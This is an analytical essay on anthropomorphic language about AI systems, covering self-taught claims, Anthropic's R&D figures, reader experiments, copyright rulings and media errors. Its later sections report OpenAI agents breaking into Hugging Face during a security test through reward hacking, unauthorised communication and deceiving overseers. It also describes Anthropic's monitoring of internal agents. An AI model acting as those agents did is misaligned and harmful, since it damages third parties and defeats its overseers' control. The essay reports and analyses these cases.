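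Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind system that played Atari video games without built-in rules or tree search. He suspects that DeepMind tried that system on Go and it failed, but he has no record of this. He can make his argument without one, because the published ratings already show how much the search contributed.

Nothing on his list tells the program which moves are good, so it would be fair to write that AlphaGo Zero worked out how to play Go well from the rules, without human games to copy. "Without help from humans" is wrong, because people supplied the rules and the learning method. Go also suits this method unusually well. A computer can apply the rules perfectly and identify the winner of every game without a person marking the results.

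### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a language model called R1-Zero. *Nature* published the research that September and announced it in *Volume 645 Issue 8081* (2025) under the heading "Self-help", mentioning "minimal human input".

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek built R1-Zero from a base model with 671 billion parameters, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning, so R1-Zero received no worked solutions to imitate after pretraining.

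Instead, DeepSeek gave the model questions with known answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. A fixed prompt told it to write out its reasoning before its answer. Software compared the answer with the correct one, or ran the model's code on test cases. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, an attempt earned 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A second reward encouraged the required format, but neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek decided against using another model to mark the reasoning, because a model in training may find ways to get high marks without solving the problem.

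Outsiders know less about the training questions. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes their sources as unknown. DeepSeek's own paper lists fewer than 90,000 reasoning questions, but its training figures imply about 208,000. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, which the paper counts as 1.6 passes through the data.

### One update, with numbers

The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the training software compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

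weight = (reward − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation

DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers, but this example uses eight, two of them right, and leaves out the format reward. The mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards typically lie from the mean, is 0.433. Each right answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.

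The update makes tokens in right answers more probable and tokens in wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these weights. Other parts of the formula limit how much the model can change in one update. Because each weight applies to a whole answer, faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result also becomes more probable.

Rare results have the largest effect. If seven of the eight answers are right, each of them gets +0.38, while the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the correctness reward does not favour any answer over another. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will produce a right answer in fewer than 2 per cent of its groups of 16. The method therefore depends heavily on what the model can already do at least occasionally.

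During training, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. A researcher quoted in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) considers it "fairly clear" that pure reinforcement learning can give very high performance. "Pure" refers only to this stage of training, because the base model had already processed trillions of tokens of human text.

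### "Self-evolution" and the "aha moment"

DeepSeek described the improvement as "self-evolution". R1-Zero's answers became longer as training went on, and more of them went back over earlier steps. DeepSeek attributed the growing length to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", but at least part of the growth followed an external modification. The paper reports that the engineers doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200, and that answer length and scores both jumped as a result.

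The most quoted evidence is a solution in which the model stops halfway through an equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and starts again. The paper also calls this an "aha moment" and links it to a sudden rise in the use of the word "wait" during training. For a person, an aha moment is the experience of suddenly seeing how something works. The text alone doesn't show that the model had any such experience, or that the behaviour was new.

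In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu and colleagues tested whether R1-Zero's tendency to reconsider its steps was new. They ran the DeepSeek base model from which R1-Zero started on 500 mathematics questions. The base model already wrote "aha" and "wait" and proposed to verify its work. R1-Zero did this more often, but answers in which it reconsidered its steps were not necessarily more accurate.

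The human tone and the behaviour can also occur separately. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites an attempt to repeat DeepSeek's result. In that attempt, the model learned to correct itself in complicated ways without exclaiming. A journalist who looked only for the exclamation would have missed the self-correction, which is the more useful skill.

Researchers were still arguing about this in October 2026. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces the use of "wait" through several stages of training and finds that models mostly inherit the habit from earlier stages. It cites two 2026 studies on the other side. One treats such phrases as something that reinforcement learning discovers, and the other reports that self-checking emerged in a model with about a trillion parameters. But according to *Inherited, Not Invented*, neither study reported how often the base models had already used these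 phrases. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much the training added.

The critics find support in DeepSeek's appendix, where the company says the base model had processed a large amount of written reasoning, so it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages the model had processed contained many answers from OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not include them on purpose.

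DeepSeek didn't release R1-Zero as its main product, partly because the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, R1, human annotators rewrote examples of reasoning in a conversational style. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 often writes "I", because DeepSeek found that users prefer this. The company warns that the style may lead users to trust the model too much, and that its vivid reasoning mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". The extra training hardly changed the AIME score, which rose to 79.8 per cent, but it raised a score for following instructions from 46.6 to 83.3.

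### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Even if a model already wrote "wait" before training, its mathematical ability might be new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models given this kind of training with their base models. They found that the base models could already generate the reasoning that the trained models used. As training continued, the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed. Six popular versions of the method gave similar results.

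Training can raise a model's average success rate while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 40 per cent of its attempts and problem B in 2 per cent, and training changes these rates to 100 and 0. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 21 to 50 per cent. But in 200 attempts at B, the base model has a 98 per cent chance of solving it at least once, and the trained model has no chance.

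However, 200 attempts are of little use to someone who needs the answer to B unless they can tell which one is right. Making a model reliable is therefore an achievement, even if the right answer was among its earlier attempts. With many attempts, a model may also reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 200 random guesses have about an 18 per cent chance of including the right one. Researchers who want to show that a base model could already solve a problem therefore have to check its reasoning as well as its answers.

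The conclusion of Yue and colleagues fits what Venhoff and colleagues found when they looked inside models, that an earlier model mostly lacked control over reasoning moves it already had. But the conclusion can't hold for all reinforcement learning, because AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and became stronger than any person. One difference is that AlphaGo Zero always had something to learn from, because every game of Go has a winner however badly both sides play, whereas a language model may fail every attempt at a hard mathematics problem.

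A planned order of problems, or curriculum, might overcome this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, in reply to Yue and colleagues, that such training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. In principle, practice on easier problems could lead a model to sometimes solve a hard problem it had always failed, and the reward could then reinforce those successes. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, so the two positions may be compatible. They also found that a model can learn new reasoning patterns by training on the output of a stronger model.

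None of these results would justify saying, without qualification, that a model "taught itself" an ability. If the ability was already present, it came from pretraining on human text. If a curriculum or a stronger model added it, somebody chose that curriculum or model.

### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (2025) removes the human questions as well. A language model invents programming puzzles and then tries to solve them. It might write a program that adds the largest number in a list to the list's length, and choose 4, 9, 2 as the input. The training software runs the program and gets 9 + 3 = 12. It rejects programs that contain errors, perform unsafe operations or give different results each time.

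The model can use this material for three kinds of puzzle. It can predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that produces 12, or work out the program from several inputs and outputs. In each case, running code can show whether the solution is correct.

This is closer to the self-taught pianist than R1-Zero was, because the model produces its own exercises. But the procedure starts from a pretrained model, so the subtitle's "zero data" applies only to the training after that. The developers also chose the kinds of puzzle and the number of rounds. "Zero" means something different in each of the three names, as the table shows.

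| | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | DeepMind chose winning at Go | DeepSeek chose questions with checkable answers | the developers chose three kinds of programming puzzle |
| Who supplied the data? | the program, by playing itself | people wrote the pretraining text and DeepSeek supplied the questions; the model wrote the solutions | people wrote the pretraining text; the model wrote the puzzles and the solutions |
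| Who defined the reward? | DeepMind, using the rules of Go | DeepSeek, using correct answers, tests and a required format | the developers, using the results of running code |
| Who set the stopping point? | DeepMind, after about 3 days and, for the larger version, 40 days | DeepSeek, after 10,400 steps | the developers, who fixed the number of rounds in advance |

AlphaGo Zero produced all of its own games but did not decide why it was playing them. This makes it almost the opposite of the pianist, who depends on other people's music but decides what to do with it.

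The reward also limits where such methods work, since a computer can't reliably judge whether an essay is good. DeepSeek says it used human annotation for tasks it couldn't reliably check automatically, and considers such tasks an open problem for pure reinforcement learning.

### Claude "leads" 26 per cent

Companies also use finished AI systems to help build new ones. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure is based on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any person.

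At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. Anthropic rated its work from internal records, including Slack messages. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

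In ordinary English, the person who leads a project usually decides what it is for. At AL4, the person who writes the instruction decides that. "Claude does most of the work on about a quarter of our research and development, under supervision" would be closer to the definition. Press reports moved further away. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the same work as "driven by" Claude. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* says that Claude is "directing" it, but also says that humans provide "supervision and direction". McDermott would have recommended publishing only the label AL4, which does not imply that Claude directs the work.

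The figure has other weaknesses. Anthropic measured itself and says it used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders can't read its Slack messages. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to bring in independent evaluators. The percentage also depends on how one counts work. Deciding what kind of model to build next may take one meeting, while writing the code takes weeks. The rise since February is more informative than the 26 per cent, as long as Anthropic rated both months the same way.

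A person who "supervises" AI agents may not see most of their work. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. An automatic monitor checked each action before the agent could carry it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reached a person. These checks are meant to detect dangerous behaviour, and employees may also examine the results of the tasks they assign.

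### Writing "its own code"

Three months earlier, Anthropic had published figures on how much of the company's code Claude wrote. Headlines included The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. "Its own code" can mean Anthropic's code or Claude's. The second reading suggests that Claude is rewriting itself, but Claude's abilities depend mainly on its parameters, which come from training. Code that Claude writes can still contribute to building AI by becoming part of the software that trains a new model. The Next Web adds that human review of the code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so people still decide what the company uses, at least for now.

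Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the document behind these reports, treats full self-building as one of three possible futures. In the other two, as The Decoder summarises them, either progress stalls or AI does ever more of the work while people keep control of its direction. Anthropic places itself on the path where people keep control.

As evidence of progress, Anthropic cites a test in which AI systems receive the code and data behind a published paper and have to reproduce its results. The systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing results is a valuable skill, but the test doesn't measure whether a system can do original research, because the question and the answer are already known.

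### Two unpublished papers

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues from Princeton University and other institutions tested whether AI agents could do original research (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). They gave the agents the central questions of two good papers that had not yet been published, so the agents could not have found the answers in their training data. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the questions, and the papers' authors graded the results.

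The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The main runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and a further run on one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Both companies have since released stronger models. Two papers are also a very small sample, and graders who have spent months on a question may undervalue an approach unlike their own.

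The result is compatible with Anthropic's figure, since a company can hand much of its engineering to AI while its staff still choose the questions and judge the answers. In the experiment, too, people chose the questions, the time limit and the graders. If the agents had succeeded completely, they would have demonstrated AL4, which is original research on a question from somebody else, but not AL5, which also requires AI to find the question.

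## What the words do to readers, court rulings and blame

A headline saying that Claude "leads" a quarter of Anthropic's research matters mainly if it changes what people believe or do. Critics of anthropomorphic wording usually assume that such wording does, and they fear that it makes readers trust AI systems too much and lose sight of the companies behind them. Researchers have begun to test this, and their results support the critics less than one might expect. Courts and newsrooms provide a different kind of evidence, in the form of individual cases in which somebody relied on a word.

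### ELIZA, and the difference between design and description

Joseph Weizenbaum presented the program ELIZA in 1966. In its best-known role, it imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed. If someone wrote "I am unhappy", it could reuse their words to ask how long they had been unhappy. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Researchers now use "ELIZA effect" for people's tendency to see more understanding or empathy in a program than its workings justify.

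ELIZA's users reacted to the program's own output, whereas a newspaper reader who reads that "the AI understood the question" has only a journalist's description. So even if a chatbot that writes "I" makes people feel that somebody is there, a journalist's choice of verb may not have the same effect.

### Who gets the credit for a portrait?

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. Obvious, a group of artists in Paris, had made it with a neural network trained on old paintings. Christie's announced that the picture was "not the product of a human mind". Obvious had apparently reused code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer, who received none of the money.

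*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people recruited online read a short account of how an AI-generated artwork came about. One version presented the AI as a tool used by an artist, and the other as an artist acting by itself. Participants then rated how responsible the AI and various people were for the result, and divided a $400,000 award or fine among those people.

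The published statistics imply at least 320 participants. If there were 320 in two equal groups, the effects in standard deviations were roughly as follows. A plus sign means the party received more when the text presented the AI as an artist.

| Party | Responsibility | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | +0.29 | not included |
| The technologist who created the learning algorithm | +0.35 | +0.49 |
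| The artist who used it | −0.38 | −0.60 |

These effects are modest. With a difference of 0.38, a randomly chosen reader of the "tool" version would rate the artist as more responsible than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The printed p-value for the AI system is 0.0004, but the test statistic next to it implies about 0.005; the result is statistically significant either way.

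Epstein and colleagues point out that their experiment changed both the human-sounding language and what the AI did in the story, so it doesn't show that the words alone caused the shift. A reader who learns that the AI worked independently has a good reason to give the artist less credit. Saying that a system "taught itself" is also a claim about who did what. If the claim is wrong, readers who accept it will assign credit wrongly even if they reason well.

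### Trust in products that "know" and "decide"

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, came closer to changing only the wording. They invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two personal assistants and two surveillance drones. For each product they wrote two pitches of under 80 words, one using human terms, such as verbs of knowing or deciding, and one avoiding them. The 954 participants saw one product from each pair in human terms and its rival in plain terms. They said which product they would trust more for their own use, which would give its users better output, or both.

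The human terms made almost no difference. People favoured them in 51.0 per cent of the 4,985 choices about personal trust and 50.9 per cent of the 4,968 choices about output, and neither figure differs significantly from an even split. One of the four researchers was Emily Bender, who has warned against anthropomorphic language in her own writing, so the result can't be explained by a team that hoped to find no effect.

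The exceptions were personal assistants and recommendation services, for which people preferred the human terms about 56 per cent of the time, and drones, for which they preferred the plain terms in the first of the two rounds. Five of the researchers' 32 tests on individual pairs came out significant, but one or two would be expected to do so by chance. Between the rounds, the researchers swapped the types of human wording among the products. People preferred human terms for personal assistants both times, which suggests that the kind of product matters more than the kind of wording.

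Participants in the study had to choose one product even if they distrusted both, and some explained that they had picked the lesser of two evils. The study can therefore show whether human terms give a product an advantage over its rival, but not whether years of such language from a whole industry have raised people's trust in all its products.

### Eight pages of "thinking" and eight pages without it

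In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer texts and asked about more opinions. Between January and May 2026, people in the United States read seven or eight pages of edited news articles, press releases and white papers about either language models or recommendation systems. One version stated that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the other had "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. After the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, 718 remained in the four main groups. Another 97 had read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

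The researchers measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. A factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the data are five times as probable if the wording has no effect as if it has one. For the two technologies together, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures. These included who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of AI, and whether AI is good for society. The evidence was inconclusive on the remaining measure, whether AI will match human teachers.

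For language models alone, the evidence was weaker. Seven measures favoured no effect, five were inconclusive, and the question about teachers weakly favoured an effect. Hou and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Dorsch and Deroy that found no overall effect of such language on judgements about AI products.

Readers of the articles about catastrophic risks became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe. One sitting is therefore long enough to change these opinions, which makes the null results for them informative. But even these articles hardly changed how people ranked the responsibility of users and developers. That ranking may be hard to shift with any text, so the null result on developers' responsibility is less informative.

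Hou and colleagues leave open whether repeated exposure has a larger effect. Their participants had presumably been hearing about AI that "thinks" for years, so one more article, with or without the word, may change little.

### Why the experiments disagree

Epstein's participants judged the event they had just read about, and the text was their only source on who had done what. Hou's participants ranked responsibility in situations the articles had not described, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. The results are compatible if wording matters mostly when it supplies facts the reader lacks.

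The results of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) fit this explanation. The study varied the facts of a story, giving an AI different levels of agency. Participants blamed the human more than the AI when the AI had little agency, and the AI more than the human when it had a medium amount. Blame for the developer did not differ significantly with the AI's level of agency.

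Few people who read that a Google program "taught itself" Bengali know what was in its training data, which puts them in the position of Epstein's participants. Researchers could easily test the effect of that wording by giving two groups the same article about PaLM, with "taught itself Bengali" in one copy and "picked up Bengali from its training text" in the other, and then asking whether Google had given the program any Bengali. If the answers differed, the wording would have caused a factual error, which is easier to interpret than a change in trust.

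Choosing a milder verb might not help much. *Learn, Achieve, Predict, Propose, Forget, Suffer* (2025) examined descriptions of language models and found that "learn" tended to appear in those people had labelled anthropomorphic. So did "predict", the verb deflationists use when they say a model only predicts the next word.

### Is training a model like teaching schoolchildren to write?

American courts have tested the comparison between machine learning and human learning in copyright cases, more directly than any survey has. Authors have sued AI companies for copying their books to train models, and the companies usually claim "fair use", which US law permits without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Under the first factor, a "transformative" use,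 one with a new purpose or character, counts in the defendant's favour.

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other on whether training AI on copyrighted books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on three authors' books was fair use and "exceedingly transformative". He compared the model to a reader who hopes to become a writer. The authors had argued that language models would produce a flood of competing works. Alsup answered that this was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to competing works, and that copyright law does not protect authors from this kind of competition.

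In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria called the analogy between training a model and teaching children to write "inapt". He said teaching children is "not remotely like" creating a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works in very little time. He thought that damage to the market would often make training without permission unlawful, but he ruled for Meta because the 13 authors in the case had presented hardly any evidence of such damage. He added that his decision did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

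Neither result depended entirely on the word "learning". Alsup could have found the training transformative without mentioning schoolchildren, partly because the authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books. His answer to the argument about competition is harder to defend without that comparison.

The comparison did not protect Anthropic over its other copying. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books to build a permanent library, and Alsup refused to accept this as fair use. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The issue that cost it the most money was therefore how it had obtained the books, and the ruling on that issue would have been the same even if Claude learned exactly as a child does.

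Chhabria also wrote of a model "learning", meaning that it picks up statistical patterns from text, and stressed that people don't read books this way. This difference helped Meta under the first fair use factor, because copying a book to train a model had a different purpose from reading it. Under the fourth factor, the difference between teaching a pupil and building a product hurt the company. Meta won because of the missing evidence rather than either comparison.

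The two judges disagreed more about economics than about minds. Alsup was right that authors can't charge a pupil because their books influenced her style. But a child who could write a million novels a week would damage the market for novels, however she had learned to write. Chhabria's objection is about the scale of the output, so a literalist and a deflationist could both accept it.

The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, considered the same comparison in a May 2025 report, before either ruling. It rejected the argument that training is automatically transformative because it resembles human learning. It argued that wanting to learn does not excuse all copying even when people do it, and that a student may not copy every book in the library for her own education. It added that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, while training uses perfect copies and produces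 a model that can generate works at superhuman speed and scale.

The argument about the student is stronger than the contrast with imperfect memory, because it would hold even if models learned exactly as people do. The contrast needs more care because, although developers make perfect copies of books when they assemble the training data, the finished model can usually reproduce only some passages.

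Two European courts had to decide what a finished model contains. One of them, the High Court in London, considered in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* in November 2025 whether an image generator was itself an illegal copy of the photographs used to train it. The judge held that it was not, and found that its parameters did not store the photographs. She described the parameters as the product of patterns and features learned in training.

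A week later, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case about German song lyrics. OpenAI argued that its models' parameters only reflected what the models had learned from the training data as a whole. Because simple prompts produced recognisable versions of the lyrics, the court found that the models had memorised them, and it treated this memorisation as copying.

Saying that a model "learned" from a work could not have decided either case, because learning can include memorizing, as when a pupil learns a poem by heart. The courts had to find out whether anyone could get the protected work back out of the model. The answer depends on the particular work and model, and interpretability research and ordinary testing can both help to find it.

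### When a chatbot "confirms" or "apologises"

Wording can also lead lawyers to treat a chatbot as a witness. In early 2026, the publishers Hachette and Cengage accused Google of infringing copyright by training its model Gemini on books. They stated in their complaint that Gemini had "confirmed" that its training material included N. K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season*. As Ball explains, people usually know whether they have read a book, but a model has no access to its training data after training. Gemini's "yes" was a plausible answer that was not based on any record of its training data.

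The complaint also said that Gemini had produced quotations from the novel. These would be much better evidence if they were long, accurate and not taken from a web search. The word "confirmed" makes an unreliable output sound like an admission, which draws attention to the weaker evidence.

Newsrooms made a similar mistake with Grok's "apology" in January 2026. The text began "Dear Community", expressed regret in the first person, and ended with a statement that xAI was reviewing the matter. Ball suggests that journalists saw what they expected, an official-looking statement from an official-looking account. But Grok had produced the text at a user's request and had no way to investigate how the images came about or what the company was doing. Reuters later amended its story. Parker Molloy, the writer who collected the headlines, called such wording "a gift to tech companies" that would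 rather not answer for their products.

The reports misled readers only partly because of their anthropomorphic wording. *The Guardian*'s subheading "xAI says it is working to improve systems" names the company and doesn't imply that the chatbot has a mind, but it was as unfounded as "Grok apologises". The underlying error was treating generated text as a company statement. A reporter who had tried to write "Grok produced an apology after a user asked for one" would have had to find out where the text came from, and would probably have discovered the error.

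Ball also quotes Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, who says AI models are "trained" and avoids saying they "learn". She finds this habit so hard to keep that she searches her drafts for every use of "AI" as a noun. Her rule might have made a lawyer hesitate before writing "confirmed", but it would not have prevented *The Guardian*'s mistake.

### Dwarkesh Patel's "civilizations"

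In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the website Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI published a report in August, and so did the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel then retold the events in an essay called "The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations".

According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, Patel described three civilizations that rose and fell one after another, and compared two of the agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. He also wrote of "brave comrades" and of agents that sacrificed themselves for the group. According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026), this account is appealing because it is easy to understand, and ancient civilizations are best known for conquest. The word "civilization",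 which Patel used to explain cooperation, therefore also suggested a threat to humanity.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies consciousness, objected that Patel had mistaken software for a person. According to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), he argued that agents simply follow their code, "just as water finds its way down a slope". His comparison illustrates how complicated behaviour can occur without feelings. But nobody at OpenAI wrote code telling the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the behaviour depended on parameters set by training. The economist Christian Catalini attributed the attack to that training, saying the agents had no evil intent and were solving the kind of problem people had repeatedly trained them on.

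Patel replied in an addendum that he would not hesitate to call an alien species a civilization if it behaved like this. He defended "the language of intention, motivation, and collaboration" for behaviour that is "impossible to make sense of" otherwise. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, quotes a version of the addendum that says "difficult" instead of "impossible", which is easier to defend. OpenAI, in Olson's summary of its report, attributed the behaviour to extreme persistence, unauthorised communication and "reward hacking", which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. That explanation does not depend on the idea of a civilization, though "persistence" still suggests something that pursues a goal.

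Henry Shevlin, the philosopher who had criticised the Associated Press's rule against such verbs, replied that too little anthropomorphism can also mislead, Nosian Magazine reported on 3 September 2026. The blogger Sean Goedecke argues similarly in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that treating AI systems as human-like predicts their behaviour much better than a purely statistical picture does, because developers train them on human text and then deliberately give them a personality. A security team that thought of agents only as text predictors might not expect them to divide up a task or hide what they were doing.

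Even people who dislike human terms find them hard to avoid. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped with research for the essay, told Axios it was "extremely hard" to discuss the incident without such terms. He compared earlier cheating by AI systems to pupils looking at an answer sheet, and the new kind to a whole class secretly planning to break into the teacher's office. Olson criticises Patel's wording but also writes that the agents "deceived their human overseers".

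Venkatesh Rao, another blogger, warns against taking successful predictions as proof. He argues that a system can act competently based on a story that badly misdescribes the real causes, and that the story goes uncorrected because the actions succeed. He applies this to both the agents and the people interpreting them. Like Claude's account of its addition, the agents' written reasoning is not a transcript of the computation that produced their actions.

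Rao's warning is a good reason not to infer feelings from an agent's notes, but it doesn't refute Shevlin, whose point can rest solely on whether such words help predict behavior. Patel's words are easier to judge one at a time. "Collaboration" leads readers to expect that agents will share information and work, and they did. "Brave" implies that the agents were afraid and overcame it. There is no evidence for this, and it doesn't help predict anything. "Civilization" suggests customs and institutions that last for generations, but these groups lasted weeks at most. One can therefore accept Shevlin's principle and still think Patel went too far.

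### Does such wording excuse the company?

Several critics were more concerned with OpenAI's responsibility than with the agents' inner life. Saying that agents "conspired" and "escaped" puts the focus on them, and readers may wonder how to control rebellious machines instead of why a company tested them without adequate safeguards. Olson points out that OpenAI admitted it had noticed warning signs months earlier and not acted on them. Seth made a similar complaint about where attention was going, and Catalini argued that the real problem was the race between companies, which gives them an incentive to neglect security. In an earlier article, Anika Collier Navaroli of Columbia Journalism Review had accused AI companies of presenting their systems as human-like to avoid accountability for flaws that people designed into them.

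Describing something as an agent doesn't logically excuse the people in charge of it. If a tiger escapes, a zoo that knew it wanted to get out is more to blame than one that had no idea. A journalist could write that the agents "wanted" a high score and then ask why OpenAI had rewarded high scores so strongly and contained the agents so badly.

The experiments do not show that such wording makes people hold developers less responsible. In the study of the AI-generated portrait, presenting the AI as an agent increased the responsibility that people assigned to the technologist who created the algorithm and decreased the responsibility they assigned to the artist who used it. Hou and colleagues found evidence against any substantial effect on developers' responsibility. None of these studies involved a company that, like OpenAI, both built a system and ran the test in which it did harm, so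 the wording could increase or decrease the responsibility people assign to such a company.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya feared that people would use Patel's essay to argue for shutting down open-source AI, whereas another critic expected the wording to protect companies from scrutiny. Neither had evidence of how readers had reacted.

Mechanical language can also hide the role people played. Comparing the agents to water running down a slope may make the break-in sound like a natural event for which nobody is to blame. Seth clearly didn't mean this, because he criticised OpenAI's security and testing procedures, but the comparison alone doesn't identify who should have prevented the break-in. To assign blame, it helps more to state who trained the agents, who ran the test and what they already knew than to find the right verb for what the agents did.

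### Moral standing

Seth also worries, Gizmodo reports, that people who get used to human terms for AI systems may conclude that the systems are conscious and deserve legal rights. Patel's vocabulary suggests that agents have interests that count for their own sake, as a dog's do, which would give them moral standing. According to Olson, he described shutting down agents as a form of death, and the word "sacrifice" implies that they had something to lose. If stopping a program counts as killing it, engineers might hesitate to stop one that is doing damage.

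Freire and colleagues stress that having agency doesn't automatically mean having welfare or moral standing. A writer can therefore say that an agent planned something without suggesting that it deserves sympathy.

None of the experiments on readers measured whether human terms lead people to grant AI systems rights. In the survey that Cappelen and Dever cite, few American adults considered ChatGPT sentient. But a single survey can't rule out the gradual change that Seth fears, especially as chatbots become more convincing.

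A rule against ever describing AI systems as having interests could also be a mistake, because if some future system did have them, the rule would make them harder to notice. Shevlin argued on the Wisdom of Crowds podcast *Just How Worried Should We Be About AI?* that AI systems already have a kind of agency, and he ended with a plea for giving them moral consideration at some point. Troy (2026) notes in *The AI Consciousness Trap with Dr. Anil Seth* that the "constitution" Anthropic uses for training includes the possibility that Claude is conscious, and that this coincides with preparations for what could be the largest stock offering in history. The company's commercial interest is a reason to want evidence from outsiders, though it doesn't show that the company is insincere.

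Comparing people and machines may also affect how people see themselves. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, suggests that people who hear a language model talk like a person may start to think that people work like language models. An employer might then see staff as producers of text whom software can replace, and a court might more readily explain a careless act as the output of earlier inputs than ask what the person should have considered. Capraro presents these effects as hypotheses and says there is no direct evidence for them yet.

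Writers who don't want to prejudge a system's moral standing can usually describe what it did in more detail. "One agent sacrificed itself" could become "one agent gave up its own task so that others could continue". The longer sentence still reports the surprising behaviour, which security engineers need to know about, but leaves open whether the agent had anything to lose.
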